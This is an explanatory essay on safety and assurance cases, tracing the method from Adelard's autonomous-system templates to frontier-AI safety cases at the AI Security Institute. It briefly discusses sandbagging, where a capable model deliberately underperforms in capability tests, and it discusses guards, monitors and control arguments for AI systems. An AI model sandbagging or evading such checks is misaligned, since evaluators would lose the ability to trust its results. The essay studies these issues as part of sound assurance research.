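Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the final percentage to compare arguments, find weak areas and decide where more evidence would be worth gathering, but they do not treat it as a measurement. This is a sensible use, though some practitioners doubt that anyone can reduce a careful assessment to a number. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) say that problems of interpretation, subjectivity, scale and trust have limited the adoption of numerical methods. They propose letting people express confidence in ordinary, deliberately vague terms, which their software combines.

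### Evidence that assurance cases work

The manifesto relies mostly on practical experience to support the idea that writing an assurance case makes a system safer. Bloomfield and Rushby write that assurance cases have served traditional safety-critical systems well, and report using the new ideas with some success in training and research projects. Neither claim is based on a comparison of similar systems developed with and without assurance cases.

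That comparison would be difficult to make because serious accidents are rare, and companies that write careful safety cases probably differ from others in many ways that affect safety. The manifesto proposed evaluating Assurance 2.0 in industrial projects, drawing on Graydon's work on "efficacy hypotheses" for safety cases. It might also help to run a smaller experiment, in which researchers plant 20 known flaws in a case, give it to two groups of reviewers, and see whether the group using Assurance 2.0 finds more of them. This would test whether the method exposes bad arguments, but not whether it prevents accidents.

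Few practitioners seem to use Assurance 2.0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that, in a study of 19 practitioners, at most two identified it as a way of gaining confidence. The researchers still chose it for their work on general AI systems because they considered it among the most developed approaches to numerical confidence.

### The Dstl templates

Adelard applied these ideas to machine learning in the templates it wrote for Dstl, the UK defence laboratory (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time. They contain the most detailed set of CAE structures for autonomous systems that Adelard produced in this period. The team refined them using public feedback and two workshops, where defence staff and outside experts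 looked for defeaters.

The authors did not want a template that engineers merely fill in, like a standard form for a will. They intended the structures as scaffolding, with discussion to help engineers adapt them and explain their own reasoning. Three of the templates correspond closely to gaps that TIGARS had found:

| Template | Gap in the cart's safety case | Main claims in the template |
|---|---|---|
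| Requirements | Developers had not settled what the cart and its network must do | The requirements are well defined, complete and valid |
| Sensor with machine learning | Test results did not show how the network would perform in use | Trials, data, training and verification together justify confidence in the sensor |
| Adaptation | Retraining could introduce new faults | Agreed changes are adequate, people implement them correctly, and the organisation can manage further change |

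The requirements template begins by replacing "the system has this property" with "the system meets these requirements". Engineers can test the second claim more easily, but they need a side claim that the requirements capture the property.

The template has two lines of support for the learned sensor. One is real and simulated trials, and the other is how developers built and checked the component, including how they collected and curated its data. A separate chapter covers the sensor and its monitor as a combined system. This matters because a monitor can become less effective when developers improve the network it watches, as Terrosi and colleagues later showed.

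The adaptation template develops the three claims about future behaviour from the TIGARS outline. It covers changes to the system and to how the organisation makes changes.

The templates also come with lists of typical defeaters, or sources of doubt. Some apply almost anywhere, such as an incomplete case, personal bias or insufficient test coverage. Engineers add the defeaters that might apply to a claim, then change the case until it addresses them.

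For the claim "the sensor detects pedestrians on the estate", the doubt about test coverage might become "none of the test pictures shows a wheelchair". The developers could add 500 pictures of wheelchairs, retest the network and record the result as new evidence. That would deal with wheelchairs, but a reviewer could raise the same doubt about crutches, prams or people carrying ladders.

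## The same reasoning applied to AI systems since 2024

A developer who answers such doubts one by one is trying to show that the network itself deserves trust. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this the trustworthiness perspective. For critical systems, they prefer the dependability perspective, in which engineers assume as little as possible about the learned component and surround it with safety monitors called guards. Confidence then rests mainly on conventionally built and assured parts.

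They require near-complete understanding of any component on which safety depends, and nobody understands a trained network that well, so they prefer guards. The two perspectives are ends of a spectrum, and a safety case can take some "credit" for the network's good behaviour. The authors published the report in July 2024 and updated it in June 2025.

### Why testing cannot replace understanding

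Bloomfield and Rushby's argument against relying on testing starts from the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers who know only that a system has run for n hours without failing put the chance of another n hours without failure at about 50%. Even 50% confidence in a billion hours without failure would take about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

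Aircraft makers need far less testing because they start with prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if conventional assurance has made the makers 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, n hours without failure can support a prediction for the next 10n hours. If the first year of service needs 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing is enough, and ten copies of the system could complete that in six weeks. The formula given earlier for building confidence from past operation puts confidence in that first year at about 96%.

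A learned component has no comparable starting point, so the authors warn that the calculation may not be available for it.

They also think the public will expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They wrongly convert one death per billion miles at 25 miles an hour to 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, when the correct figure is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. This error does not affect their conclusion, because a rate 100 times lower than their figure for human drivers is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, close to the aircraft target.

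### Guards that also have to see

A guard needs information about its surroundings. Conventional positioning is enough for a guard that keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area, but one that keeps a car away from cyclists has to detect them, which may require another learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this the central difficulty and say researchers have neglected it while concentrating on the guards' rules.

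For systems with a specific function, they recommend conventional last-second protection, such as emergency braking, and several different perception components to make that protection less likely to be needed. They also suggest dividing the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions a system is designed for, into "micro-ODDs". Each would have its own guard, and the vehicle would need a reliable way to recognise which micro-ODD it was in. The golf cart might have one guard for an empty straight path and a stricter one for passenger stops. Designers can also make perception easier by changing the surroundings, for example by giving a shuttle its own track.

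### When nobody knows what the system is for

The developers of a large language model cannot list the hazards of every use, because the model can write an essay, a contract or a computer program, and other companies build products on it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite text, which may come from someone improving their English or from someone hiding plagiarism. The two requests may be worded identically, so a guard would need information about the user's situation to distinguish them.

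They conclude that general guards built into such a model cannot provide automatic protection or assurance. They advise developers to provide programming "hooks" so that whoever builds a particular application can add guards for it. A hospital could then stop its appointment assistant from recommending drug doses, a rule that would not suit a pharmacist using the same model.

The model could also present its answer as something like a proof, so that an automatic checker can test the reasoning and the facts. Bloomfield and Rushby expect only limited assurance from this, because the approach assumes that the model and the checker fail independently.

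They consider guards infeasible for AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Such a system may be dangerous because it does exactly what it was meant to do, or because its goals conflict with human interests. They call for research into cognition, language and cooperation as a basis for aligning these systems with people. Since this is a research programme, the dependability perspective has least to offer for the systems that could cause the most harm.

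### CAE at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Its *Safety cases at AISI* applies the term to a model's training as well as its deployment. At the institute's conference that November, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* what developers of advanced AI could learn from critical systems such as flight control.

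CAE's clearest route into this work is a template for cyber risk by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the institute, say that Adelard's 2021 templates influenced its structure, and they thank Robin Bloomfield for feedback. The template sets out an "inability" argument, that a model cannot cause a certain harm even without safeguards. One line of claims runs roughly as follows:

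1. Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model does not make conventional cyberattacks easier. (There is a parallel claim about novel attacks.)
3. It cannot help a technically minded non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
4. It does not reach the apprentice's level on a set of exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system.
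5. The test results reflect the model's full ability.

The argument moves from the third claim to the fourth by substitution, which relies on a side claim that the exercises predict the model's usefulness in a real attack. The golf cart's laboratory test needed a similar side claim, that YOLO would respond to a printed car as it did to a real one. Goemans and colleagues record a defeater for this step, which is that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model performs badly on.

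The fifth claim has no real equivalent for the cart, because a capable model might deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. Testers may also fail to give the model the right tools or instructions, as they might with any complicated system.

A few months later, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Assurance 2.0 to a seven-part fragment of this template. To be 95% confident in the fragment's main claim, the researchers needed 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures, especially for predictions about the future. Independent lines of support for the same claim could make the requirement easier to meet.

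The researchers also had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel of models can also repeat the same mistake.

The practice has spread beyond the institute to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* reports that some companies are attempting initial cases for models already in production. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates of claims, arguments and evidence for AI, including templates for models that change after release and for tests with no known right answer.

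### No fixed use and no accident rate

Claims, side claims and defeaters needed little change to apply to general-purpose models. The attempt to calculate confidence also carried over, with the same difficulties as before. The developers of these models lack a stated use for them and a rate of harm to compare with a target.

The cart's developers had not decided how it would be used, but they could have done so by committing to operate it only on a private estate. A company that sells a general-purpose model cannot restrict its use that narrowly without selling a different product. It can forbid certain uses, but it then has to detect prohibited use.

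Waymo can count injuries per million miles because crashes are reportable and miles of city driving are reasonably similar. A million conversations with a model may range from recipes and homework to an attempt to break into a power station. If the attempt succeeds months later, perhaps nobody will connect it with the model. Attackers also choose what to ask and can keep trying. If a model refuses 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

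Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold, "unacceptable" risk, because nobody could justify the precision of a numerical one. They say the core challenge is perhaps uncertainty about completeness, since developers cannot be sure they have identified every way the system could cause harm. This is the same problem as with pedestrians, but with many more cases to represent.

An inability argument also stops being valid once a model gains the ability. The developer must then argue that safeguards prevent the harm (a "control" argument) or that the model will reliably choose not to cause it (a "trustworthiness" argument). These correspond roughly to Bloomfield and Rushby's two perspectives. The control argument again raises their question about what the guard can recognise, and the trustworthiness argument depends on confidence in behaviour that nobody fully understands.

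### Objections from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) support safety cases but think AI developers use the term without following enough of the method. They object that most work on AI safety cases concerns the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. An AI developer might similarly have to justify its training methods, or a decision to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

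They also point out that the cyber template supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument, which makes it easy to miss that the evidence does not match the claim. The claim is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, but the evidence concerns plans to monitor for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline. Those plans could support the weaker claim that the developer will notice an attack and respond. The template does list two relevant defeaters: harm may happen faster than the response, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

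Goemans and colleagues had said that a complete safety case covering a model's whole life was not yet feasible. That is a fair reason to publish a partial template, but a weaker reason to rely on one. As Feakins and colleagues argue, the success of safety cases in other industries is a reason to use them for AI only if the methods behind that success are adopted too.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

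Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote the TIGARS notes on formal verification and static analysis, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of replacing established safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives, which they call "safety revisionism". They are particularly concerned with military uses, where they think this lowers standards and speeds up adoption.

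During the Cold War, the first risk analyses of nuclear systems established risk thresholds that society accepted, and engineers still judge critical systems against them. Governments have not agreed on equivalent thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West's best argument is that AI developers have promoted their own instead, influenced by talk of an arms race and by speculative "existential" risks. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic deliberation about acceptable harm, and say that foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) must meet the same assurance requirements as other safety-critical and defence systems. In November 2026 Khlaaf was still distinguishing real safety concerns from what she regards as unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and pointing to the established field of risk assessment, according to the AI Now Institute.

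Their argument about risk thresholds also reveals a weakness in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues assume that somebody outside the safety case has already decided what risk is acceptable. If nobody has, the developer can choose the threshold and then validly argue that its model meets it. A proof that a model increases successful attacks by less than 5% shows that the risk is acceptable only if there is a good reason for choosing 5%.

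Supporters of safety cases reply that developers are already releasing models on the strength of arguments they have not written down. According to Goemans and colleagues, those arguments are largely about what the models are unable to do. Writing them out lets an outsider see, for example, that the conclusion depends on whether a set of exercises resembles real attacks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that safety cases can expose flaws in risk assessments, and adds that they can accommodate new methods as the technology changes. The reply is strong because a faulty side claim is worth finding whatever the threshold, but it does not settle who should choose the threshold.

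In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby thought the only feasible way to anticipate disruption from AI was voluntary or compulsory scrutiny within the companies developing it, combined with public disclosure and debate. They cited American aviation, where some company engineers act on the regulator's behalf because they know the product best. They admitted that this arrangement is open to regulatory capture, as the scandal over Boeing's MCAS flight-control software showed.

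The two positions are partly compatible. Developers may be best placed to find hazards in their own models, and a public body could still set the acceptable risk and have others check the case. But Khlaaf's objection applies to any arrangement in which the companies do both.

### Having a case and understanding the system

Even an independent reviewer may approve a case without understanding it. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) warns that assurance is drifting towards producing documents, and that AI tools could make this worse by generating consistent, convincing cases faster than anyone can absorb them. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

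Bloomfield draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that understanding a subject means being able to use an account of it to reason, explain and act. The account may omit or simplify details, as engineering models do, if this makes the important features clearer. It must also be coherent and grounded in suitable evidence. A long list of true claims may therefore provide less understanding than a shorter account that explains how the system could fail.

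The paper proposes an Understanding Basis, a document that would justify why the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. It also proposes that a developer or decision maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, setting out what they understand, which doubts remain and why they accept those doubts. Reviewers could test the person's understanding by inserting plausible but faulty AI output, or by asking the person to defend the reasoning without AI assistance.

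Suppose a manager who has to approve the golf cart for passengers has a 400-page safety case and knows that the network found 2,997 of 3,000 test pedestrians. Under Bloomfield's proposal, the manager should also be able to explain that the LiDAR is the only protection in the camera's blind spot and that it missed or misjudged an obstacle there. They should also be able to say what further result would make them withdraw the cart.

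This demand differs from the near-complete understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby require of critical components. The manager does not need to know what each weight in YOLO does, and nobody could explain that. An Understanding Basis could stop someone from unknowingly accepting a risk, but it would not make the network easier to assure.

Bloomfield helped develop a Clarissa tool that assembles CAE cases from reusable theories and adds evidence and defeaters. It is meant to let reviewers concentrate on whether the theories are valid and relevant. The paper lists reasons this may fail: checking a theory may be as hard as checking the case, and reviewers given a finished argument may lose the discussions in which people notice problems. Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary, with trials still to come and the relationship between an Understanding Basis and an ordinary safety case still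 to be worked out.
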